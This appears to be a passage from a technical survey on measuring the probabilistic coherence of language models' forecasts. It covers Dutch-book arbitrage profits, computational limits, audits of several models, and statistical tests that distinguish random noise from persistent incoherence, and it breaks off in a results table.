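*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) sets the limit at the agent's starting wealth. The bettor exploits a difference between how much a model values a payoff now and how much it expects to value it after updating. If D is the total variation distance between the distributions behind these two valuations (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the bettor can take at most D/(1 + D) of that wealth for certain. The agent in the table pays 1.2 for tickets that return 1, so it loses 0.2/1.2 of its outlay, which is the same fraction with D = 0.2.

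The bettor could also have a separate limit of 1 on his stake in each quote. De Bona and Finger prove that for unconditional quotes his largest guaranteed profit is then the smallest possible *sum* of corrections. They adapted this limit from the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of −1, 0 and 1. They allowed fractional stakes too, after showing that under her rule no Dutch book can be made against some incoherent lists. The bet on Z above needs a fractional stake because the model would gain 0.1 at a stake of 0 if rates fell, and 0.2 at a stake of 1 if they did not.

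The two limits treat multiple faults differently. One of De Bona and Finger's examples has a pair of quotes of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for "not A", and another pair of 0.7 for B and 0.8 for "B and C", although "B and C" cannot be more likely than B. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 for each pair and also for all four quotes together, since the bettor gains nothing by dividing his stake between two equally bad faults. With a limit of 1 per quote, each pair yields 0.1 and all four quotes yield 0.2. The arbitrage profit therefore measures the worst fault, while the profit under a limit per quote adds the faults up. Staffel argues in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that a particular Dutch-book measure and a matching distance best capture an agent's overall incoherence.

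*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses a weighted average of the corrections, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, quotes of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for "not A" score 0.05. If the evaluator adds two quotes about something else that need no correction and keeps the weights equal, the score falls to 0.025, while the arbitrage profit stays at 0.05. Kato fixes the questions and weights in advance to avoid this.

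Kato also gives an example of a model that is calibrated on every event it is asked about but incoherent on every input. The model quotes 0 for A on half of its inputs and 1 on the other half, and is right every time. It always quotes 0.5 for "not A", which is calibrated because "not A" happens half the time. The two quotes add up to either 0.5 or 1.5, so the arbitrage profit is always 0.25.

### How the choice of events changes the result

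Andrews and Sarkar note that the arbitrage profit never falls when the evaluator adds events, because the bettor can ignore them, and often he should. Schervish and colleagues describe an agent that will pay 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for tickets on three events, exactly one of which will happen. Selling all three tickets guarantees a profit of 0.6 on a total stake of 3, or 0.2 per unit. Selling only the two expensive ones guarantees 0.5 on a stake of 2, or 0.25 per unit.

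A new quote can raise the arbitrage profit a lot even if it is compatible with each of the others separately. De Bona and Finger consider a list of this kind. Suppose a model quotes 0.52 for "A and B" and 0.50 for "A and not B". These sum to 1.02, so the arbitrage profit is 0.02/2, or 0.01. Then add a quote of 0.8 for A. It is compatible with either of the first two quotes alone, but their sum should equal it and is 0.22 higher. The arbitrage profit rises to 0.22/3, or about 0.073.

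De Bona and Finger use such lists to prove that no measure can have all three properties that researchers had asked for. The measure would have to be zero exactly for coherent lists, change gradually with the quotes, and ignore any quote outside a minimal contradiction (a contradictory set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed). While the first quote is above 0.50, the only minimal contradiction is between the first two quotes, so the measure would have to ignore the 0.8. When the first quote reaches 0.50, that contradiction disappears, but the three quotes still conflict because the first two now make A certain.

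Two models' arbitrage profits are therefore comparable only if the evaluator asked both about the same events. A low profit on a few loosely related questions may just mean that the bettor had few bets to combine.

### How hard the search is

Walley's condition itself puts no limit on the stakes. To check it, Nakharutai and colleagues study a program that minimises the agent's gain in its best outcome. The minimum is zero if the gambles avoid sure loss. Otherwise there is no minimum, because the bettor can always increase the loss by raising the stakes. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a negative value, but that value shows only that a sure loss exists, not how large the arbitrage profit is.

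Nakharutai and colleagues also make the program smaller by measuring every gamble relative to its gain in one chosen outcome. If no gamble loses in that outcome, the set passes immediately, because assigning the outcome probability 1 gives every gamble a non-negative expected gain. They compared three algorithms on randomly generated sets of gambles. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of permitted solutions, did poorly. Without a limit on the stakes, this set is a cone whose only corner is the origin, so the method can take many steps without making progress. Their improved version of the primal-dual method, which solves for stakes and probabilities together, was at least three times as fast as the others on large problems, but the choice of method made no noticeable difference on small ones.

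Andrews notes that the time to solve the linear program grows only polynomially with the number of events and outcomes. But the number of outcomes can grow very fast. Andrews and Sarkar's four return ranges give four outcomes for one day, 16 for two days and 256 for four. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no propositions give more than a billion.

With arbitrary logical formulas, even finding out whether a suitable outcome exists can be hard. Suppose a model quotes a probability of 1 for a formula. That quote is coherent exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Checking coherence therefore includes the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. This makes checking coherence NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and none exists unless P equals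 NP.

De Bona and Finger report that the check itself is NP-complete when the quotes are rational numbers. If *m* quotes are coherent, they fit some distribution that gives positive probability to at most *m* + 1 outcomes, so a short list of outcomes and their probabilities is enough to prove coherence. Solvers often use column generation, which starts with a few outcomes and adds others only when they could improve the solution. The method can handle thousands of quoted probabilities.

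An agent with limited computing power may therefore be unable to make all its probabilities coherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence to guide an agent that is uncertain about logic and mathematics.

An evaluator can also limit how many quotes the bettor combines. Dragonevskiy allows him at most *k* at a time, and only if a rule of inference connects them. For a fixed *k*, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of quotes, and each group needs only a small linear program. The bettor's best profit never falls as *k* rises, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once he may use every quote. But with a small *k* he can miss faults spread over many quotes. Suppose a model gives each of five candidates a 22 percent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Any four of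 these quotes are coherent, so a bettor limited to four bets finds nothing. If he can bet against all five candidates, he can guarantee a profit of 0.1 on a total stake of 5, or 0.02 per unit.

The ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues also work on small groups of two to four questions. They cover negation, paraphrase, implication, several combinations of "and" and "or", and conditional probability. One of them would catch the interest-rate example, because it compares the quote for X with the value implied by the two conditional quotes and the quote for Z.

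### Letting the prices move

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite without limiting the stakes. They treat the model's stated probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker, a trader who adjusts the price as others buy and sell. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p′* earns log *p′* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it does not. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the questions in the group.

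Suppose the model quotes 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. The bettor moves these to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, he loses about 0.106 on the first question and gains about 0.117 on the second. If it does not, he gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. Either way he earns about 0.010. For quotes *p* and *q* on an event and its negation, the best guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

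| Quotes for an event and its negation | Arbitrage profit, total stake of 1 | Profit against the market maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

When the error in the sum shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the arbitrage profit falls by a factor of ten and the market maker's loss by a factor of about a hundred. Small fluctuations around 0.5 therefore hardly affect the market maker's loss. It is much more sensitive near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points can change the odds many times over. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when this loss reaches 0.01, a threshold they chose to match a model that gives the two main US parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning the presidency.

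They use a second score, which measures the violation in standard deviations. The score assumes that each quote is a true probability *p* plus an independent random error with variance σ²*p*(1 − *p*), as if the model had estimated the probability by running a simulation of the world 1/σ² times. For a question and its negation, the score is the distance of the quotes' sum from 1, divided by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) plus a small constant to avoid division by zero, with the two quotes used as *p* and *q*. Quotes of 0.50 and 0.60 then score 0.14, and quotes of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.30. Paleka and colleagues chose σ² to set how strict the check should be, and left estimating how much a particular model's answers vary to later work.

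## What the test finds in current language models

Andrews and Sarkar ran the full linear program on the answers of fifteen models and found a positive average profit for each. The profit varied by a factor of about a hundred.

### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

The test covered 100 stock-days, chosen by drawing 50 trading dates at random from between 15 August and 23 December 2025, and two stocks for each date. The period starts just after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the returns cannot have been in its training data. The prompts showed real dates but left out the name of the stock.

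The other models were GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, five Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 5, Fable 5, and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. Each answered the 14 questions once per stock-day, with every question in its own session. These fourteen models gave 19,600 of the study's 365,100 answers, and GPT-OSS-120B gave the rest. Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for every follow-up experiment, partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials on other data, and it later turned out to have the lowest profit of the fifteen models.

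### The size of the guaranteed profit

| Forecasts | Mean arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Coherent forecasts rounded to four decimals | at most 0.00005 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, next trading day | 0.0021 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one day two, five or ten years ahead | 0.0080, 0.0070, 0.0077 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, next trading day | 0.199 |
| A model that answers 0.5 to every question | 0.25 |

The last row is a calculation, added for scale. If a model gives each of the four return ranges a probability of 0.5, the bettor sells the model all four tickets for a total of 2 and pays out 1, making a profit of 1 on a total stake of 4. Mistral Small 3.2 came fairly close to this level of loss.

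The arbitrage profit is also the distance from a model's answers to the nearest coherent set, so it can be read in percentage points. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's answers would become coherent if each moved by at most 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points.

Even the smaller figure is forty times the rounding limit, so rounding cannot explain it. It is an average over five passes (complete rounds of the questions), each with its own linear program, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only six. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore measurably incoherent about next-day returns, but few users would notice an error of this size. Its forecasts for a single day years ahead were nearly four times as incoherent, with little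 difference between a day two years away and one ten years away.

### Coherence and accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar also measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). All fifteen models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, where lower is better. The difference in profit was statistically clear in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but the difference in Brier score was clear in only 32.

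Part of the reason is that daily share returns are hard to predict. Suppose the returns, divided by their standard deviation, followed a normal distribution centred on zero. A forecaster who knew that distribution exactly would still expect a Brier score of about 0.205 over the 14 events. Nearly all of the score would then come from randomness that no model can remove, leaving little room for good and bad forecasters' scores to differ. On questions where knowledge helps more, accuracy might vary as widely as coherence.

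The two rankings of the models were nonetheless very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement follows mathematically. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier theorem, shows that replacing an incoherent list with the nearest coherent one lowers the total squared error whatever the outcome, by at least the square of the distance between the two lists. This straight-line distance is never smaller than the arbitrage profit, so a profit of 0.2 implies a reduction of at least 0.04, or about 0.003 per question over 14 questions. Incoherence alone therefore worsened Mistral Small 3.2's Brier score by at least about 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

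The rest may reflect that stronger models do better at both. Paleka and colleagues suggested this in 2024, when they found correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 between their arbitrage score and the Brier score on two sets of forecasting questions. In the newer study, the training data of some of the fifteen models may also have included the returns, which would make the accuracy figures less reliable.

### Questions that link two stocks or several days

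For each of the 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar also showed GPT-OSS-120B the histories of both stocks together. They asked the 14 questions about each stock and then 16 joint questions, one for each pairing of a range for stock A with a range for stock B. The joint probabilities must be consistent with the probabilities for each stock. For example, the four probabilities that A falls in its lowest range while B falls in each of its ranges must add up to the probability that A falls in its lowest range.

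Without the joint questions, the profit on both lists is the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit of 0.0021. The answers about one stock were also less coherent than in the baseline, although the only change was that the prompt now contained another stock's returns.

Questions linking several days also raised the profit. This comparison is valid only within one forecast horizon, because the number of days ahead that the prompt told the model to think about also changed its answers about the first day. Those answers were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

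Part of any such increase is built into the measure, because adding questions can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four about the ranges for stock A and four joint questions. In a "linked" set, the joint questions all concerned the same range for A, so their probabilities had to add up to the quote for that range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerned a different range for A, so each probability only had to be no larger than the quote for its range.

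Suppose a model's quotes are 0.16 for A falling in its lowest range, and 0.03, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03 for the four joint events within that range. The four joint quotes add up to 0.18, which is 0.02 more than the quote for the range itself. In a linked set, this gap involves all five quotes and gives the bettor a profit of 0.004. A dispersed set includes only one of the four joint quotes, which is well below 0.16, so the bettor finds nothing wrong.

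Linked sets gave a mean profit 0.00097 higher than dispersed sets for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar experiment with two days. Linked sets contain an extra equation that must hold, so the test can detect more of the errors in the quotes. The difference isn't evidence that the model gets confused when events are closely related, because each question was asked in its own session and the model had no information about which set its answer would be used in. In the two-stock experiment, every joint question also belongs to equally many linked and dispersed sets.

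Older results fit this explanation, though imperfectly. Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, on questions from prediction markets. It failed 65 percent of the checks that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A or B) + P(A and B), but only 27 percent of the checks that an event is no more likely than its consequence, which a wide range of answers can pass. However, it failed 48 percent of the checks on "or", which also allow a range of answers.

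### Why passing the complement check says little

The simplest check is whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to one. The 14 questions about a stock form seven such pairs. A model could pass on all seven by quoting 0.3 for each of the four ranges, 0.7 for each range's complement, and 0.5 for every event made up of two ranges. But its probabilities for the four ranges add up to 1.2, so the bettor can sell it a ticket on each range and make a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit of stake. A model that always answers 0.5 also passes, although the bettor's guaranteed profit against it is 0.25 per unit of stake.

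Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that took GPT-4o mini's answers to a question and its negation and adjusted them so that a bettor could not make a guaranteed profit from them. The forecaster became more consistent on negation, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

The negation check was also a poor guide to accuracy. On questions generated from news articles, its arbitrage score had a correlation of −0.36 with the Brier score, so forecasters that violated it more tended to be slightly more accurate. For the check that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the correlation was 0.71 on the same questions and 0.92 on the prediction-market questions. These correlations are rough because there were so few forecasters, but they don't support using the negation check in place of the whole test.

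### Audits outside the stock market

Failing the complement check is still informative, and models have failed it often. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, on 517 uncertain claims, many about history or science. Freedman and Toni paired each claim with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version, had the models rate them, and averaged five answers to each prompt. On average across the models, the ratings for a claim and its negation added up to more than 15 points above or below 100 percent in 64 percent of cases. An error that large corresponds to an arbitrage profit above 0.075. GPT-4o did better but still had errors that large in 46 percent of cases.

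The models also failed to give the narrower claim a lower probability in 42 percent of cases, and the broader claim a higher one in 28 percent. These two figures overstate the incoherence, because Freedman and Toni counted a tie as a failure. Giving 70 percent to both a claim and its narrower version is questionable, but no bettor can use the tie to guarantee a profit.

A more recent audit in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) used real forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society to build ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive events add up to one, a narrower event is no likelier than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B answered in separate chats. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than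 half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book. A one-point mismatch counts the same as a thirty-point one, so these results cannot be compared with the profits on share prices.

Two other audits show how extreme confidence can hide incoherence. Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen reasoning model factual questions that require two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Answering the full question correctly requires getting the second step right, so the model's confidence in its full answer should never exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the answer to the first. The model's stated confidence broke this rule in only 4.9 percent of cases, mainly because nearly all of its numbers were close to 1, which left little room for a violation.

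In a different check, on another set of questions, Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had given to the same question. At most one of those answers can be right, so the total should be no more than 1, but it differed from 1 by about 5 on average. A bettor who sold the model a ticket on each answer at its stated confidence could often collect several times what he might have to pay out.

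They also measured confidence by how often 16 sampled replies agreed, and by that measure the model broke the two-step rule in 31 percent of cases. This larger figure comes from the spread of the replies, not from the probabilities the model stated.

Dragonevskiy computed arbitrage profits for four small open models from the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" or similar answers. Before the experiment, he decided to treat a median profit below 0.05 as negligible incoherence. All four models met that standard, with medians between 0.000 and 0.024. But the largest, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, almost always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a model that always does this passes many of the checks automatically.

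The median also hid how much this model's failures depended on the topic. On bets involving negation and paraphrase, the median profit from betting against it was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for comparisons of river lengths. An evaluator who asked mostly about capitals would therefore have passed the model. The maximum profit for a pair of quotes is 0.5, which occurs when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation.

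Other researchers have exploited such faults or tried to correct them. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books against language models, as well as money pumps, which are sequences of trades that drain money from an agent whose preferences are circular. Li and Sreedhar (2026) combine arbitrage audits that don't require known outcomes with methods for repairing the forecasts. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, penalized a model during training for being open to Dutch books. This improved its coherence more than training it on which answers were correct, including on material unlike the training data.

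Training can help, which is evidence against one reading of an earlier theoretical argument. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) proves that a language model's probabilities must break the laws of logic, and concludes that models will accept losing bets. The proof treats a sentence and its negation as two separate strings of text. If any other string has a positive probability, the probabilities of these two must add up to less than one. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each sentence, so the proof doesn't rule out a model stating 0.3 for an event and 0.7 for its negation.

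### One domain, default settings and a single pass

The comparison of fifteen models uses only one kind of question, about the range of a standardised daily return, always with the same wording. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the ranking might change under other conditions. In their own experiments, irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise GPT-OSS-120B's profit about tenfold, and asking all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated it.

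They also left each model's reasoning at the provider's default setting, so some differences between models may come from how much each one reasoned before answering. Andrews describes research on other axioms of rationality in which models complied much better when they used more reasoning tokens. None of these audits includes a model released after September 2026.

The fourteen other models each answered the questions only once. One pass covers 100 stock-days, which is enough to estimate the average profit of a bettor who takes one quote per event, but it can't show whether a model would repeat its errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes to 95 percent of the questions, so chance contributes little to the bettor's profit against it. Mistral Small 3.2 answered only once, so the bettor's profit of 0.199 against it could include a good deal of random variation.

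## Random noise in the quoted prices

A model whose quotes vary at random will almost always fail the exact test for a sure loss, even if its quotes are coherent on average. To find out whether the averages are coherent, an evaluator has to collect repeated answers and work out how much profit the noise alone would give a bettor.

### Why a coherent but noisy model fails

An evaluator who asks about only one event can't find a sure loss, because any quote from 0 to 1 is coherent. If the evaluator also asks about the event's complement, the two quotes form a point in a square, and they are coherent only if the point lies on the diagonal line where they sum to 1. A line has no area, so if the quotes contain continuously varying random errors, the chance of landing exactly on it is zero. The same holds for Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about a share's return. In a coherent list, the probabilities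 of three of the four ranges determine all 14 quotes, so the coherent lists form a three-dimensional set in a 14-dimensional space, and that set has zero volume.

Models round their quotes, so some noisy pairs sum to exactly 1. If each quote has two decimals and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 9 percent of pairs do.

The errors don't cancel out in the bettor's profit, because he sees the quotes before deciding whether to buy or sell both tickets. For quotes *p* and *q*, his profit per unit of stake is |*p* + *q* − 1|/2, so errors in either direction earn him money.

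The arbitrage profit is a convex function of the quotes. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the profit against the average of several lists of quotes is therefore never higher than the average of the profits against each list. Likewise, the expected profit is at least as high as the profit against the expected quotes. If the expected quotes are coherent, the profit against them is zero, but the expected profit is positive unless every list the model gives is coherent.

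Suppose a model's quotes for an event and its complement average 0.6 and 0.4, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ = 0.03. Their sum then has a standard deviation of σ√2, or 0.042. The average size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so the sum differs from 1 by an average of 0.034 in either direction. The bettor's expected profit is half of that, σ/√π, or about 0.017 per unit staked. This is eight times the mean profit against GPT-OSS-120B on next-day returns, even though the quotes in this example are coherent on average.

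Asking more questions makes the false alarm larger. The 14 questions about a share form seven complement pairs, and the bettor can put his whole stake on the pair with the largest error. If every quote has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, his expected profit is at least 0.037. By the same calculation, noise alone could produce the whole profit against Mistral Small 3.2 if the errors were very large, with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

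The evaluator can't correct for noise by subtracting the profit that noise alone would produce. Suppose the average quotes sum to 1.04, so that the profit against them is 0.02. With the same noise as before, the expected profit is about 0.024. Subtracting the 0.017 expected from noise alone leaves 0.007, about a third of the true figure. The two effects do add in the mean squared gap between the sum and 1, which is 0.04² from the incoherence plus 0.042² from the noise.

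### Stated probabilities as measurements

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, studied the same problem in people. In one example, one of the three gave probabilities for how another would die: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural cause. These add up to 0.95, so a bettor could buy all four tickets and make a guaranteed profit of 0.0125 per unit staked. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 in four such quotes would give him 0.012 on average, so the profit in this example may come only from imprecise answers.

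Lindley and his co-authors compare incoherent stated probabilities to a surveyor's measurements. The measured angles and distances usually contradict plane geometry, but the surveyor attributes this to measurement error and looks for a consistent set of values. In what they call the internal approach, the person has, in some sense, a set of coherent probabilities that get distorted when the person states them, and the analyst tries to recover them from the stated numbers. In the external approach, an investigator with coherent probabilities of their own treats the stated numbers as evidence and updates on them.

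The internal approach assumes that the underlying probabilities are coherent, so it can't show whether they are. Testing that assumption requires an estimate of the measurement error, which Lindley and colleagues explain is hard to get from people. A surveyor can measure the same angle again, but a person asked the same question again is likely to remember their earlier thoughts and answers, so the second answer isn't an independent measurement. A language model has no such memory in a new session, so an evaluator can ask it the same question a hundred times and average the replies, which reduces the random error by a factor of the square root of the number of replies.

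### Testing the average quotes

Let *m* be the list of quotes the model would give on average over unlimited repetitions of the same prompts. The exact test checks whether one observed list equals Mπ for some probability distribution π, where M records which events happen in each outcome. The statistical version uses noisy estimates of *m* to test whether *m* itself equals Mπ for some π. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes no difference because, as Matta and colleagues put it, separate prompts give separate estimators of quantities defined on one shared probability space.

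Economists have developed tests for problems of this form. Fang, Shaikh and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients*, test whether an estimated list β equals a known matrix times some *x* with no negative entries. For quotes, the matrix is M with an extra row of ones, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1. The test checks for two kinds of violation. There may be no solution at all, as when the quotes for an event and its complement don't sum to 1, or every solution may have a negative entry. The earlier quotes of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for both are an example of the second kind, because they imply 0.5 for A alone and 0.4 for B alone, which leaves −0.1 for neither.

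Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, apply a similar test to household spending in the UK. Each year's survey covers different households facing different prices, so they cannot check a single household's choices for consistency. They test whether the population's choices could come from a mixture of rational households with different preferences. Each column of their matrix is one pattern of choices that a rational household could make, and a mixture of such households gives a weighted average of the columns. Coherent quotes are likewise a weighted average of the columns of M, where each column is one outcome.

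They ran 57 tests on seven-year periods between 1975 and 1999, with spending divided into three, four or five types of goods. In 52 of them, the estimated choices were not a mixture of rational patterns, so an exact test would have rejected the hypothesis. But the statistical version gave no p-value below 0.13. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a violation at least as large as the one observed. Sampling error could therefore explain all 52 violations.

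### How large a profit noise can explain

To set a threshold for a language model, an evaluator can simulate a coherent model with the same amount of noise. The evaluator asks each question several times, averages the answers, and computes the arbitrage profit against the averages. The linear program also yields a coherent list as close as possible to the averages. The evaluator then repeatedly adds noise to this list, matching the size and shape of the noise in the model's answers, and computes the profit each time. If the real profit exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the average quotes are coherent.

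When answers to a complement pair have a standard deviation of 0.03 and each question is asked once, noise alone produces a profit above 0.042 in 5 percent of cases. If the model quotes 0.62 and 0.42, the profit is 0.02, which is well within the noise. If these quotes are instead averages of ten answers each, the 5 percent threshold falls to 0.013, and the same profit is evidence of incoherence.

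Small violations take many repetitions to detect. If the average quotes sum to 1.01 and the noise is the same, the evaluator needs about 140 answers to each question for an 80 percent chance of detection. A model that passes a test with five repetitions may therefore still be incoherent.

The threshold also depends on the events. With one answer to each of the 14 questions about a share, the threshold is at least 0.057, because the bettor can choose among seven pairs and many other combinations. An evaluator who used the threshold for one pair would fail too many coherent models, so the simulation has to use exactly the same events as the real test.

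*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) estimates the effect of noise on complement pairs from only two answers per question. The researchers tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability directly instead of writing text, on 160 items, some of them pairs of sentences and others medical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. The researchers asked Jev whether each label applied and whether it did not, then sent every request again a few minutes later.

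For each pair, they added the two probabilities in each round and subtracted one round's sum from the other's. A model's persistent errors are the same in both rounds, so they cancel and leave only noise. The difference contains the noise of both rounds, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of the noise in one round's sum. Dividing the average size of the difference by √2 therefore gives the average violation that a coherent model with the same noise would show. This is exact if the noise is normally distributed and approximate otherwise.

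The sums of Jev's probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times this noise floor, so nearly all of the violation must come from something other than variation between identical requests. The direction of the errors supports this, since Jev tended to give too much probability to "yes" and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

### Why resampling can mislead

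The bootstrap is a standard way to simulate noise. The evaluator repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the model's existing answers and recomputes the result for each sample. Without adjustment, the bootstrap gives the wrong threshold here.

The observed averages are almost never exactly coherent, even if the true ones are. Samples drawn from the raw answers scatter around these incoherent averages, so the simulated profits include the violation that the evaluator is testing for. The threshold then nearly always exceeds the observed profit, so the test almost never rejects anything. The evaluator can fix this by shifting the simulated quotes so that they scatter around the nearest coherent list.

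Another problem arises when the model gives some outcomes a probability close to zero. Suppose its true average quotes imply exactly zero probability for three outcomes. In the sample, the estimate for one might be slightly negative and the estimates for the other two slightly positive. The nearest coherent list raises the negative estimate to zero and may leave the other two positive. If it does, noise simulated around this list will rarely push those two below zero, although in fresh data each would be negative about half the time. The simulation therefore produces too few violations, the threshold is too low, and the test rejects coherent models too often.

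Kitamura and Stoye solve this by requiring every column to have at least a small positive weight, both when they find the nearest list and when they measure violations in the simulation. This makes constraints that are nearly tight in the sample exactly tight in the simulation. In their trials on artificial data, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time rejected it 1.6 to 7.2 percent of the time in the difficult borderline cases. Without the adjustment, the test rejected the true hypothesis too often.

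In one simulation by Fang and colleagues, with 2,000 observations, a more conventional test based on bootstrapped standard errors rejected a true hypothesis in over 15 percent of samples instead of the intended 5 percent. Their own test stayed close to 5 percent and needs only one linear program per simulated sample.

Their guarantee, however, requires the number of observations to be large compared with the square of the number of estimated quantities. For 14 quotes that square is 196, so five rounds of answers are far too few. With so few rounds, even the basic bootstrap understates the noise, because the answers lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With five answers per question, its variance estimate is a fifth too low on average.

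The boundary matters more for questions about unlikely events, such as a minor candidate winning an election, than for the share-price questions. In those, all four return ranges have probabilities well above zero, so moderate noise rarely makes one negative.

### Many tests at once

If an evaluator tests 100 stock-days separately, each at the 5 percent level, a coherent model will fail about five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 100 is below 1 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, limits these false failures but makes each test much less likely to detect real incoherence. For one complement pair with the noise used above, it raises the threshold from 0.042 to 0.074.

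To judge the model as a whole, the evaluator can instead test the average profit. Noise gives the bettor 0.017 on average, and the average over 100 independent pairs varies little, so a mean profit above 0.019 would be significant. The evaluator still needs the Bonferroni correction to say which particular stock-days are incoherent.

The bettor's search through combinations of bets needs no separate correction if the evaluator simulates the complete linear program. Each simulated profit is also the best of all possible combinations, so the threshold already accounts for the search. An evaluator who instead runs dozens of individual checks and reports the worst result has to correct for the number of checks.

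### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

*Sampling noise* is variation among answers to the same prompt. *Rewording noise* is variation among answers to differently worded prompts about the same event. *Persistent incoherence* is the part of a violation that remains after the evaluator averages out or subtracts the noise.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used the law of total probability to measure this remainder in seven models. If Z is a factor with several possible states *z*, then P(X) = Σ P(*z*)P(X given *z*). In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the past accuracy of some of them and says that each source is either careful or careless. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful with probability 0.258, and the probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if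 it is careless. These probabilities satisfy the law, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call. Other items involved diagnosing a fault in a machine or judging a claim made up of several smaller claims with invented names. Some prompts stated every number, while others used only words such as "usually".

He then compared the model's direct answer for X with the value implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and called it the residual. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent, but much less near 0 or 100 percent.

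For some items, he asked every question in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This gave three residuals for each instance, meaning one item tested with one choice of Z. His model of them is

*r*ᵢₖ = μᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the persistent residual of instance *i*, and *e*ᵢₖ is the noise in wording *k*, with mean zero and variance σ². The variance among the three residuals, averaged over all instances, estimates σ².

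Averaging the three residuals reduces the noise variance to σ²/3, so the expected square of the average is μᵢ² + σ²/3. Potash therefore takes the mean of the squared averages over all instances, subtracts σ²/3, sets any negative result to zero, and takes the square root. The result is the typical size of the persistent residual, which should be about zero for a model that is noisy but coherent.

| Model | Mean residual, one wording | Noise (σ) | Persistent residual, with 95% interval |
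|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
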